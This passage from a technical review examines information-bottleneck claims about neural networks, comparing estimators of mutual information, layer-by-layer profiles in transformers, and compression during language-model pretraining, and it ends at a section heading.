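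*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2021 thesis by the 2017 paper's first author, raises a more specific objection. Saxe et al. used one set of bins for every ReLU layer and epoch, scaled to the largest activation anywhere in the network. The thesis argues that this makes the estimate for one layer depend on unrelated activity in other layers. It criticizes the fixed noise level in their kernel density estimates on similar grounds.

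The objection has merit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations in a ReLU network could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so nearly all the activity of some layers could fall into the lowest bin. They chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. For the kernel density estimator, they scaled the noise to the layer's largest activation.

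With these adaptive estimators, some ReLU networks compressed. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, some compressed first and then fitted the labels, some only fitted the labels, and others had hidden layers that barely moved on the information plane. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average over 50 networks. But Chelombiev and colleagues found compression on average with ELU, Swish and centred softplus. These activation functions do not level off at both ends as tanh does, so compression does not require that kind of saturation.

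Adaptive bins correct a real fault, but they measure how well separated a layer's states are relative to its own activations, while fixed bins use one absolute scale. The adaptive result is therefore not a true value that the fixed bins missed. Saxe et al. similarly argued in their defence that the choice of bins or noise is an assumption, separate from the accuracy of the estimator. In the linear networks, they could calculate the information exactly once they had made that choice.

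### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues also trained a tanh version of the 2017 network with noise in its hidden neurons. Information in the three-neuron layer rose until epoch 28 while the states spread out. It began to drop around epoch 80, when states from the same class started to cluster. Later, as the neurons saturated, the clusters moved into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information fell further.

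They then trained the network with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Most neurons no longer saturated, tight clusters did not form, and compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. The test loss did not rise, whereas without the penalty it started to rise around epoch 3,200, while two layers were compressing. This experiment comes closest to testing how removing compression affects generalisation, although the penalty may have helped in other ways.

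Clustering also explains results that seem to conflict. A linear network with the 2017 layer widths compressed because its narrowing layers projected the inputs into fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. The linear networks of Saxe et al., which did not compress, had a hidden layer as wide as the input, and their inputs were designed so that no direction mattered more than another. Goldfeld et al. found almost no compression in a noisy ReLU network, since some states gathered at zero while others moved outwards without limit.

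Because binned information also follows clustering in networks without noise, the same process accounts for the falling curves of 2017.

### Networks with finitely many states

Building the bins into the network avoids having to choose them afterwards. Lorenzen and colleagues trained the 2017 network with 8-bit activations, so each neuron could output at most 256 different values, and the next layer received only those values. With 4,096 possible inputs, they could calculate the mutual information exactly.

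Over 50 runs, the tanh network compressed in its output layer and last hidden layer, while the information in earlier layers stayed almost constant. The ReLU network compressed only in its output layer. Bins added after training therefore do not fully explain the tanh network's compression phase, but Saxe et al. were right that ReLU networks can learn the task without a compression phase in their hidden layers.

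Lorenzen and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits and found small compression phases in one that narrowed to two neurons, but that network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95% but kept the maximum possible information about the dataset in every layer except the last. With 4-bit activations, the network for the 2017 task lost more information between layers but also fitted the data less well. Coarse bins may therefore hide distinctions that a network needs to fit the data.

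Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, criticise this study because a layer of eight 8-bit neurons has 2⁶⁴ possible states, far too many to estimate entropy reliably from a sample. The objection is fair if the digit images are meant to represent all handwritten digits, but it doesn't affect the 2017 task, where the 4,096 patterns are the entire population.

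Their own networks used hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1, so a layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ states. They calculated that 10,000 test images are enough for layers of up to ten neurons, and the roughly 800 held-out patterns of the 2017 task for layers of up to seven. They trained 375 networks on four datasets, and in a large majority of the experiments, input information ended at least 25% below its peak. In one digit classifier with 96.8% accuracy, input information in the last hidden layer ended slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer's states had largely collapsed to one pattern per digit.

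These falls do not match the 2017 account of a fitting phase followed by compression. In the networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, input information was highest at the first epoch. In one image classifier, input information fell before target information had risen much.

They also correlated final input information with accuracy across networks of the same design, most of which differed in their random starting weights and amount of weight decay. Of the 17 correlations for layers small enough to measure reliably, ten were significantly positive, meaning that more compressed networks, which kept less input information, tended to be less accurate. Four were significantly negative, and three were not significant. On the 2017 task, the reliable correlations were 0.50 and 0.55. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either by discarding irrelevant detail or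 by failing to learn the task, as when weight decay is too strong. The amount of input information alone does not show which of these happened.

### Which claims survived

Compression occurs during training in some networks but not all. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) tabulated 20 entries from the literature. Six reported compression, five reported none, and nine had mixed results. The 2017 paper's first author had co-written one of the five that reported none, a study of infinitely wide networks.

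Compression reflects a loss of information in noisy, quantised and binary networks, where different inputs can become partly or wholly indistinguishable, but in the original tanh network the curves mostly measured clustering. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that the same first author co-wrote, calls the evidence on compression inconsistent and cites a finding that the fall in mutual information is essentially geometric.

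The claim that compression causes generalisation has the weakest support. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one. In favour of a link, Chelombiev and colleagues found that networks whose output layer compressed more also generalised better, but they found no significant correlation for the hidden layers. An accurate classifier's outputs cluster around the correct labels, so accuracy could cause the output layer's compression rather than result from it. Chelombiev and colleagues also found that weight decay increased compression and prevented overfitting in ReLU networks, but it could have caused the two effects separately. Compression may help some networks generalise, but it isn't necessary, because many generalise without it.

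## Measuring information layer by layer

Researchers can also compare the layers of a fixed, trained model as text passes through it. Published curves of measured information against depth fall, rise, dip in the middle or peak there, sometimes in quite similar models. A transformer almost surely keeps its whole prompt at every layer, so none of these curves shows a loss of exact information about the prompt. Their shapes depend on what the researchers tried to read from the hidden states and how.

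### The token at each position

In 2019, Voita and colleagues compared three transformers that had the same architecture, training data and starting weights but learned different tasks: translation, predicting the next token, and filling in masked tokens. For each layer, they took the states at 5 million occurrences of common tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between a state's cluster and its token.

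In the next-token model, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. In the translation model, information about the current token fell much less, presumably because the part of the model that produces the translation still needs the exact word. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. The masked model is trained to predict the token at the current position, and the test text contained no masks, so the same token was both the input and the target. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues examined positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. Information about the replacement fell with depth, and information about the original rose.

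Because mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples, they also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. By this measure, the translation model's states changed less and less from one layer to the next, while the other two models showed no such steady decline. The training task also affected the states far more than the random starting weights did.

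In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) trained a linear layer to recover the token at each position from its hidden state, then tested it on text from other sources. In RoBERTa-large, a bidirectional model, recovery declined gradually with depth. In OPT-2.7B, a left-to-right model, recovery rose sharply, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Wang and colleagues call this late decline "forgetting".

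Before the first layer, each of OPT's states consists of the token's embedding and its position, which already identify the token. The states therefore cannot gain information about their own tokens, so the early rise must mean that the token becomes easier to decode in the middle layers. The late decline may likewise mean only that the token becomes harder to decode.

Wang and colleagues convert the decoder's accuracy P into a lower bound on mutual information,

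P log₂(V − 1) − H_b(P),

where V is the vocabulary size and H_b(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. With an accuracy of 0.8 and 50,000 tokens, the bound is 11.8 bits. But the formula assumes that all tokens are equally common. If the tokens in the test text had only 10 bits of entropy, 11.8 bits would be impossible, and the corrected bound would be 6.2. The correction lowers every layer by the same amount, so it does not change the shape of the profile.

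Part of such a profile can come from the architecture. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) demonstrates this in image networks with a decoder that rebuilds the small image patches that a convolutional layer reads, or the corresponding patches of an earlier layer's output. The score, R², is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, R² started near 1.0 in seven of nine networks and fell to 0.1–0.4 by the final layer.

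However, how much a layer had to compress its input predicted recovery more consistently than its depth did. The study measured this compression as the number of directions that hold 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of output channels. This ratio's rank correlation with R² was between −0.55 and −0.91 in every network. Depth had no significant correlation with R² in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, where narrowing and widening layers alternate. Compared with layers given random weights, trained layers had higher recovery in some networks and lower recovery in others.

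Each score concerns only a layer's own input, so even together the scores do not measure what a deep layer keeps from the original image. A standard transformer has the same width at every layer, so narrowing layers cannot explain the OPT curve. Running the same decoder on an OPT model with random weights would still help isolate the effect of training.

### Entropy and geometry

Two measures of how much hidden states vary change differently across layers. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* compares states at the same position in different texts and finds that their entropy rises with depth. *Layer by Layer* instead compares states at different positions in one text, and finds that their entropy dips in the middle layers of some models.

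For the comparison across texts, the researchers put 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B. At each layer, and at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, they trained a small network to turn each state into a string of zeros and ones and then rebuild the state from it. They penalized strings with high entropy or correlated digits. They then estimated the entropy of the states by adding the entropies of the individual digits.

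The estimate increased with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, at greater lengths in deeper layers. The researchers concluded that each layer has a limited bandwidth for information about the context. Their method gave accurate values on synthetic data with known entropy, but real states are harder to measure. A sample of 262,144 states has at most 18 bits of entropy, so any higher estimate relies on the digits being independent. Removing correlations between pairs of digits does not guarantee this. The training penalty for imperfect reconstruction also uses absolute distances, and hidden states tend to grow in magnitude with depth, so deeper layers may need more digits for that reason alone.

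*Layer by Layer* uses matrix-based entropy, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation between states. On Wikipedia text, entropy dipped strongly in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a left-to-right transformer. It stayed high throughout BERT, and it varied less across layers in Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, than in Pythia. Among Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips. Repeating tokens in the prompt lowered entropy further in Pythia-410M's middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the early layers.

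The study also measured curvature, the average angle by which the path from one token's representation to the next turns at each token. A straight path has a curvature of zero, and one that reverses at every token has a curvature of 180 degrees. Larger Pythia models had lower curvature.

*Layer by Layer* attributes the dip to left-to-right training, which it says makes models filter out non-local details. As evidence, it compares five image transformers. Only AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, had a dip and its best task performance in the middle layers. But Mamba also learns by predicting the next token and has no comparable dip, so this training alone is not enough to produce one.

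Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the dip in entropy appeared when the first token's state became extremely large. Attention sinks, positions that receive much of the attention whatever they contain, appeared at the same time. The researchers propose that models first mix information between tokens, then compute with little mixing while the entropy is low, and finally refine each token's state.

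*Layer by Layer* measured entropy within each layer, and the results fit this explanation. Entropy fell markedly after the residual connection added a component's output to the existing state, but only mildly before that step. A very large first-token state would produce this pattern, because the residual connection carries it forward while normalisation shrinks it before attention. Much of the dip may therefore come from the first token alone.

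Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, tried to find the boundaries between phases of processing. They define a boundary as a sudden change in how fast I(X;Z) changes with depth. To locate boundaries, they combine the similarity of neighbouring layers' states, the accuracy of small classifiers that predict linguistic features, and changes in attention, rather than estimating I(X;Z). The combined signal had two peaks in each of eight Llama and Qwen models. On average, these were 36% and 73% of the way through the Llama models, and 11% and 51% through the Qwen models.

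The boundary locations are very uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the data, the 95% interval for each boundary in Llama-2-7B was 22 layers wide, in a model with 32 layers. Only one of the eight models had narrow intervals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions, but intervals this wide do not support their conclusion that the Llama boundaries occur at stable depths.

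They also added random noise to the states and found that the early layers of some models were 493 times as sensitive as those of others. They interpret high sensitivity as a sign of strong compression. But they did not scale the noise to the length of the state vectors, and in their formula sensitivity falls with the square of that length, so the difference between the models could come from differences in vector length.

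### The next token and the answer

Chang and colleagues report that information about the correct next token peaks in the upper-middle layers and then falls. They call the peak a "generalization ridge" and argue that the layers after it increasingly memorise the training data. They tested GPT-2 Small and Medium, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning them on reasoning tasks.

Their estimator starts with two tables of similarities, K_Z between the last-position states of different prompts and K_Y between the embeddings of the correct next tokens. It computes a matrix-based entropy S for each table and for the product of their matching entries, K_Z ∘ K_Y:

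Î = S(K_Z) + S(K_Y) − S(K_Z ∘ K_Y).

The most detailed results come from an arithmetic task for GPT-2 Small. The model reads nine numbers, each with a random distractor, and predicts the tenth. The numbers increase by a constant step and wrap around at a value called the modulus, so with modulus 13 and step 5, the number 10 is followed by 2. The model was trained on modulus 13 and was also tested on other moduli between 5 and 25. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy at each layer using early exit, which applies the model's final prediction step directly to an intermediate state.

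| Layer | Estimated target information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

Accuracy on unfamiliar moduli peaks at layer 10, as the ridge hypothesis predicts, but then falls by only 7 percentage points over two layers. Over those layers, the information estimate falls by 93%, while accuracy on the familiar modulus rises by 40 percentage points.

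The last value cannot be the actual mutual information on the familiar task. The final state is enough to identify the right answer 93.2% of the time. If the 13 possible answers are equally common, that accuracy requires at least 3.1 bits of information about the answer, but the estimate for the final layer is 0.019.

The estimator may fail here because it compares the directions of the states with a fixed kernel width of 1. At that width, two states with a cosine of 0.98 have a similarity of 0.98. If all final-layer states point in nearly the same direction, every entry of K_Z is close to 1 and its entropy is close to 0. Multiplying by K_Z then leaves K_Y almost unchanged, so the other two terms nearly cancel and the estimate is close to 0. The small differences between the states can still be enough for the final prediction step.

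With early exit at layer 8, accuracy on the familiar modulus was only 0.2%, far below the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 answers. The prediction step was trained on the final layer's output, so its failure at layer 8 does not show that the answer is absent there.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues found evidence of a difference between middle and late layers without estimating information. They froze each model's weights and trained only one multiplier per layer, which controls how strongly that layer changes the state. Training on familiar data gave the final layers relatively large multipliers, while training on unfamiliar data reduced them and favoured the middle layers. Training on unfamiliar data also raised Llama's accuracy on unfamiliar commonsense questions from 0% to 21.1%. Late layers seem more specialised to the training distribution, but this does not show that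 they contain less information about the answer.

When Chang and colleagues used a whole reference summary as the target, the estimate peaked in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen and Llama. It also increased as the models wrote more of their own summaries, while the shape of the profile across layers stayed the same.

Yang and colleagues studied a different kind of target, the emotion a dialogue expresses. To find a direction for an emotion such as "joyful", they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to interpret dialogues from the perspective of that emotion and of another, and subtracted the second set of states from the first. They used principal component analysis to reduce many such differences to one direction per layer, then projected each text's states onto the direction of its correct emotion. From about layer 12 to layer 28, a nearest-neighbour estimate of the projection's information about the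 layer-0 projection fell, while the estimate of its information about the target emotion rose.

Using the correct label to choose the projection undermines the rising curve and also limits what the falling curve can mean. The projections at two layers always share information about the label, and apart from the label each projection is a single number. The exact information between them can therefore fall only if the number at the later layer becomes a worse predictor of the number at layer 0. We can't infer anything from such a fall about the other 4,095 dimensions of the state. Text length may also affect the measurement, because Yang and colleagues add up the projections of all tokens, so longer texts can have larger sums at both layers.

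They repeated the analysis with averages of several emotion directions. When they averaged all 32 emotions, every text had the same target at a given layer. A constant has no entropy, so the exact target information is zero and any change in its estimated curve must come from the estimator, which would make this version a useful control.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the emotion directions affect the model's answers. Without intervention, the model output the correct emotion in 35.35% of dialogues. Adding the correct direction at the fourth and fifth steps of generation raised accuracy to 81.92%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 11.41%. Subtracting it while the model processed the prompt lowered accuracy to 14.13%.

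The directions influence the output. But the model had to begin its answer with "Emotion:", so the fourth and fifth steps were probably close to the emotion word itself, and adding the correct direction there amounts to supplying the answer. Adding a random direction of the same length, or the direction of a wrong emotion, would show how specific the effect is. The test does not show that the earlier fall in estimated input information helped the model answer.

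### Tasks that a prompt defines by example

A model doing in-context learning infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. After "a → b, b → c, c →", it should answer "d", but after "a → A, b → B, c →", it should answer "C". *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined the model's state at the last arrow, just before it answers.

For each pair of tasks, they divided the average variance within the tasks by the squared distance between the tasks' mean states, rather than estimating mutual information. If the average variance is 1 and the squared distance is 4, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio means that prompts for the same task give states that are close together compared with the distance between the tasks.

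Jiang and colleagues used five letter tasks and five list tasks, with 100 prompts per task and usually 15 examples per prompt. In several transformers and in Mamba, the ratio fell through the early layers and rose again through the later ones. They describe this pattern as compression followed by expansion. The ratio was flat across layers in a 6.7-billion-parameter model with random weights, so training must have produced the pattern.

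Two other measurements help interpret the curve. Jiang and colleagues copied a state from one layer, called a task vector, into a prompt without examples and checked whether the model then performed the task. The task vector worked best when taken from the layer with the lowest ratio. After that layer, early-exit accuracy rose rapidly. The middle layers thus seem to represent the task, while the later layers apply it to the question and prepare the answer. If so, the later expansion is part of producing the output and does not require the model to recover lost information.

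More examples lowered the ratio at every layer, roughly in inverse proportion to their number. Incorrect examples raised it, but performance stayed largely stable when up to 40% of the examples were incorrect. Errors near the end of the prompt did more damage than those near the beginning, because later correct examples partly offset the early errors.

*Binary Autoencoder* found a related effect in a sentiment task, where more examples lowered the estimated entropy of the final state. The study concludes that in-context learning works by removing information. Like the results of Jiang and colleagues, this can also mean that examples make the states more alike while small differences still identify each prompt. Entropy increased with depth, whereas Jiang and colleagues' ratio fell in the early layers. The two measures can differ because a ratio can fall while the total variety of states increases,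 if the tasks move apart fast enough.

### Bidirectional and left-to-right models

Kowsher and colleagues compared bidirectional models such as RoBERTa with left-to-right models such as GPT-2 on 16 datasets. They fine-tuned each model, then trained a small network on the states of every layer to estimate how much information those states held about the input and the target. Averaged over layers, both estimates were higher in the bidirectional models. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, had higher estimates than MobileLLM-600M and higher average accuracy on nine classification tasks (79.95% against 76.55%).

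The averages cannot show where in the network information rises or falls. These changes are also hard to see in the published information planes, because Kowsher and colleagues added a further 0.05 to the input information at each successive layer to keep the curves apart. In a 12-layer model, this shifts the last layer 0.55 to the right relative to the first.

The curves also show the training of the small estimating network, not that of the language model. The network's objective first rewards high input information and gradually shifts its weight to target information, so an apparent change from retaining the input to predicting the target may come from this schedule. The method also divides each estimate by the square of the number of effective dimensions in the representation. Doubling that number would reduce the reported value to a quarter even if the mutual information stayed the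 same.

A later conference version, *FlowNIB*, presents the method as a way to compare individual layers of finished models. It attributes the better performance of bidirectional models to their higher mutual information. The comparison does not establish this, because the models also differ in their training data and objectives. Access to later words could also improve performance and raise the mutual information estimates without one causing the other.

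Wang and colleagues' decoder also recovered tokens better from bidirectional models. On news text, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong tokens, was 0.88 for RoBERTa-large and 0.82 for OPT, the best of the left-to-right models. But a model that copied its token embeddings could score very well on this test without understanding the text.

### Comparing the depth profiles

| Study | What it measures | Model | Change with depth |
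|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Current token, from clusters | Next-token transformer | Falls |
| Voita and colleagues | Current token, from clusters | Masked-token transformer | Falls, then recovers |
| Voita and colleagues | Next token, from clusters | Next-token transformer | Rises |
| Wang and colleagues | Current token, with a linear decoder | OPT-2.7B | Rises, then falls |
| Wang and colleagues | Current token, with a linear decoder | RoBERTa-large | Falls gradually |
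| *Binary Autoencoder* | Variety of states across texts | Llama 3.2-1B | Rises |
| *Layer by Layer* | Variety of states within a text | Pythia-410M | Dips in the middle |
| *Layer by Layer* | Variety of states within a text | BERT | Stays high |
| Chang and colleagues | Correct next token, from kernel similarities | GPT-2 Small | Rises, then falls |
| Yang and colleagues | Layer-0 projection, from nearest neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B | Falls from layer 12 to 28 |
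| Yang and colleagues | Correct emotion, from nearest neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B | Rises from layer 12 to 28 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Spread within tasks relative to distance between them | Several left-to-right models | Falls, then rises |
| *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* | Each layer's own input, with a linear decoder | Nine image networks | Usually falls |

Many of these profiles are compatible because they concern different variables. A state can become less predictive of its own token while attention adds information about the rest of the text. States from different texts can become more varied while the states within each text concentrate along fewer directions. The states for one task can cluster together while states across all prompts become more varied overall.

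Voita and colleagues found that information about the next token rises with depth, whereas Chang and colleagues found that it falls sharply near the end. This disagreement comes largely from the estimator. In the arithmetic example, the low final estimate cannot be right, because accuracy rises. Other models may still lose some usable information about the next token in their last layers, but this kernel estimate cannot show that they do.

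Architecture and training also affect layer-by-layer measurements. A masked-token model needs the identity of the token at its own position to make its prediction, while a next-token model needs that token only as evidence about what follows. The cause of the contrast among Pythia, BERT and Mamba in *Layer by Layer* is less certain because the models differ in several ways at once. Repeating the measurements without the first token would show how much of the contrast remains.

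Voita and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measured information about the current token in next-token transformers, but only Wang and colleagues found a rise in the early layers. This difference is hard to explain, though scale is one possible cause. If early states have small norms, a decoder may learn to read them more slowly and so recover less information in a fixed amount of training. Rescaling all the states to the same norm before training the decoder would test this.

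The masked-token results also differ in that the older model recovered token information in its top two layers, while RoBERTa-large did not. The studies differed in model size, training data and measurement method. Measuring the same models with both the clusters and the linear decoder would help separate these causes.

### Choosing a layer

The clearest practical use of the profiles is choosing a layer for embeddings, the vectors that other programs use to classify, group or search texts. *Layer by Layer* tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. An engineer with labelled examples can find that layer by testing every layer on them, without estimating information.

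Entropy and geometry could help when there are no labels. In Pythia-410M, all of the study's measures were associated with performance across layers. The associations were strongest for curvature and two measures of how well a layer matches altered copies of the same text. But neighbouring layers are similar, so even 24 layers from one model provide limited evidence. Entropy alone is a poor guide. Two versions of Llama3-8B fine-tuned for embeddings were both less sensitive than the original to small changes in the text, but one had higher entropy than the original and the other had lower.

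*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) used geometry to choose a layer of Evo, a model of DNA sequences. At layer 11, the first token's state became much larger and the states collapsed into fewer directions. The study therefore took its embeddings from layer 10, also citing numerical stability and earlier findings that middle layers transfer well to new tasks. This differs slightly from *Layer by Layer*, which places Pythia's best layers around the dip itself. The position of a dip can narrow the search for a layer, but the candidates still need to be tested on the task.

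For in-context learning, Jiang and colleagues propose taking the task vector from the layer with the lowest variance ratio. The usual way to choose the layer is to copy a state from each one in turn and measure the resulting accuracy. Computing the ratio takes only one pass over the prompts, but the prompts must cover several known tasks.

Yang and colleagues used their emotion directions as a prompting aid. Their method finds similar dialogues and adds the directions for those dialogues' emotion labels to the model's states. Unlike the steering test, it does not need the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 35.35% to 43.69%, while putting full examples in the prompt lowered it to 29.55% and took nearly twice as long. Using the directions during fine-tuning gained less than 1 point over ordinary fine-tuning.

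Wang and colleagues instead changed the model to make its tokens easier to recover. They froze the last layer and trained the earlier ones with the token decoder's objective. OPT-2.7B's accuracy at classifying news rose from 70.6% to 76.0%, but the correlation between its sentence-similarity scores and human ratings barely changed, from 0.8778 to 0.8784. Comparing this model with one given the same amount of ordinary next-token training would show whether recoverability caused the improvement.

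## Compression during language-model pretraining

Layer profiles describe a finished model. Researchers need checkpoints to see whether a language model compresses its input as it learns, as the small networks of 2017 seemed to. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Conklin and colleagues used them for an unusually large information-plane study of pretraining. They report that larger models first gain information about both input and target, then lose some of the information about the input, and they conclude that pretraining produces an optimal compression of the training data. The evidence for two phases is reasonably good when the input is a single token, but the evidence that the compression is optimal is much weaker, especially for longer stretches of text.

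### Checkpoints, text and labels

The main analysis uses OLMo2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Conklin and colleagues ran the same 10,000 passages through every checkpoint they studied. They used at most 512 tokens of each passage, or at most 5.12 million token positions in total. The passages came from C4, a broad crawl of web pages that makes up a substantial part of OLMo2's training data.

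N-grams of one to four tokens serve as labels for the input and the target. Soft entropy then gives two information values for each checkpoint, one for the input and one for the target, averaged over layers. These values are the checkpoint's coordinates on the information plane, and the successive checkpoints of a training run form a path.

To summarise a point, they divide target information by input information:

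optimality = I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z).

A model with a ratio of 1 lies on the diagonal where the two values are equal, which is treated as the bound on optimal compression.

### Expansion, then compression

With single-token labels, input and target information both rose early in the 7B model's training. Input information then fell while target information stayed roughly level, so the path on the information plane goes up and to the right and then turns left. The 32B model's representations also expanded and then compressed.

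The 7B model began to approach the diagonal as its loss on C4 levelled off. In the 2017 account, compression also began once the training error had mostly stopped falling. But those networks saw the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model often sees each passage only once, so its loss flattens without fully settling.

With labels of three or four tokens, input and target information both fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because preceding and following text come from nearly the same distribution. A single adjective has different neighbours on its left and right, but preceding and following phrases are harder to tell apart, so a model can hardly compress one side without compressing the other. Wider labels also put the model closer to the diagonal. Both results may simply reflect how rarely long sequences repeat.

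The hidden states almost surely still identify the whole prompt, so a fall in measured input information means only that the states' directions separate the tokens less clearly.

The information plane also gives little direct evidence of how much of the training data the weights retain. Conklin's essay for general readers, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, starts from the fact that tens of terabytes of text become a model of some gigabytes, so the model must lose much of that text. That argument is sound, but it concerns the weights. The information plane describes the states those weights produce when the model reads a passage, and those states could keep every detail of the passage even if the weights had lost most of the training data.

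### Smaller models and longer training

The 1B model completed the expansion but not the compression. It oscillated for much of its training and drifted slowly away from the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity, and they say that models below 7B struggle to do so.

Their results for other model families complicate this threshold. SmolLM2 1.7B also expanded and compressed, but unlike the larger OLMo2 models, it did not approach the diagonal. The smaller SmolLM2 models compressed little, though their available checkpoints start rather late. In Pythia, however, the 1.4B model went through both phases, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training.

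Conklin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the amount of training data. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B, so the larger Pythia model may be undertrained and the smaller one may have had less to compress. Dividing training tokens by parameters makes the pattern easier to see.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
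|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | 4 trillion | 570 | Compresses and approaches the diagonal |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Does not approach the diagonal |

The models that compress clearly are in the middle. This fits the idea that compression requires a match between the amount of data and the size of the model, and it is a poor fit for a fixed threshold at 7B. But many explanations could fit five models from three families, and the families also differ in their data and training recipes. A better test would be to train one architecture at several sizes and save checkpoints at the same numbers of tokens per parameter.

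### How much of the state reflects local context

Conklin and colleagues also measure how much each additional token of context explains. They subtract the information for a shorter label from that for a longer one, then divide by the total entropy of the states. Most of the entropy was associated with the last four tokens. The share associated with the current token was larger in the 1B model than in the larger models, and the share associated with its context was smaller.

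The division between local and distant context is doubtful, though. If a four-token sequence occurs only once in the sample, its label identifies the passage and therefore all the earlier context. Information about a subject mentioned 300 tokens before would then count as information about the last four tokens.

The entropy that the labels don't explain is also hard to interpret. The researchers think it probably reflects finer distinctions in the rest of the context. But the soft entropy estimator spreads even a single state over several reference points, so some of this entropy comes from the estimator itself.

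### Correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues placed 75 finished open-weight models on the information plane. Most were near the diagonal, in much the same region. They compared the measurements for 47 of these models, from six families, with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or reasoning, and the sixth, IFEval, tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit.

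The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare how the models rank on two measures. Input information, target information and their ratio were measured on C4 with single-token labels, not on the benchmark questions.

| Measurement | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Input information | −0.38 |
| Target information | 0.08 |
| Ratio of target to input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

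Better models thus tended to have less input information, while target information was almost unrelated to their scores. The ratio of the two was more closely related to scores than either value alone, possibly because some differences between models, such as how widely their states spread overall, raise both values, and dividing one by the other partly cancels this effect.

A correlation of 0.52 leaves much unexplained. The usual approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.70 if the 47 models were independent, but models from one family share much of their data and design, so the real uncertainty is larger. Families also use different tokenisers, so the same passages yield different labels with different frequencies. Comparing models only within families would remove most of that difference.

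Model size is an obvious confounder, since larger models usually score higher and may also have different geometry. Conklin and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations as well, treating the number of parameters as a covariate. Such a control can matter a great deal. If size had a correlation of 0.6 with both the ratio and the scores, for example, the 0.52 would shrink to

(0.52 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.25.

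Controlling for parameters still leaves differences in the quantity and quality of training data, which affect benchmark scores at any size.

The ratio was significantly related to performance on benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but its correlation with IFEval was only 0.07. The claim about what the ratio predicts has also varied in breadth. The abstract in the conference listing of *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* mentions predicting only one benchmark, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

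Preference information had the strongest correlation, but it does not measure compression. The researchers took 10,000 examples from Tulu, a dataset that pairs each prompt with one answer that raters preferred and one they rejected. They then estimated how much the hidden states reveal about whether the model is reading a preferred or a rejected answer. A high value means that the states distinguish the two, so the result shows a benefit from keeping this information but gives no evidence that the model had to discard anything else.

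The preferred answers in Tulu are often more relevant or more correct, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why preference information is related to scores in mathematics and factual knowledge. Preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could also contribute to this correlation, because it can raise both preference information and the ability to follow instructions. Calculating correlations separately for models with and without post-training would help distinguish these explanations.

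The researchers propose using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which checkpoint to keep, because calculating it takes one pass over the text and needs less compute than running a set of benchmarks. They have not tested either use. OLMo2 1B would be a good test case because its ratio worsens late in training. A rule based on the ratio would select an early checkpoint, and running the benchmarks could test whether that checkpoint is better.

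### Whether the compression is optimal
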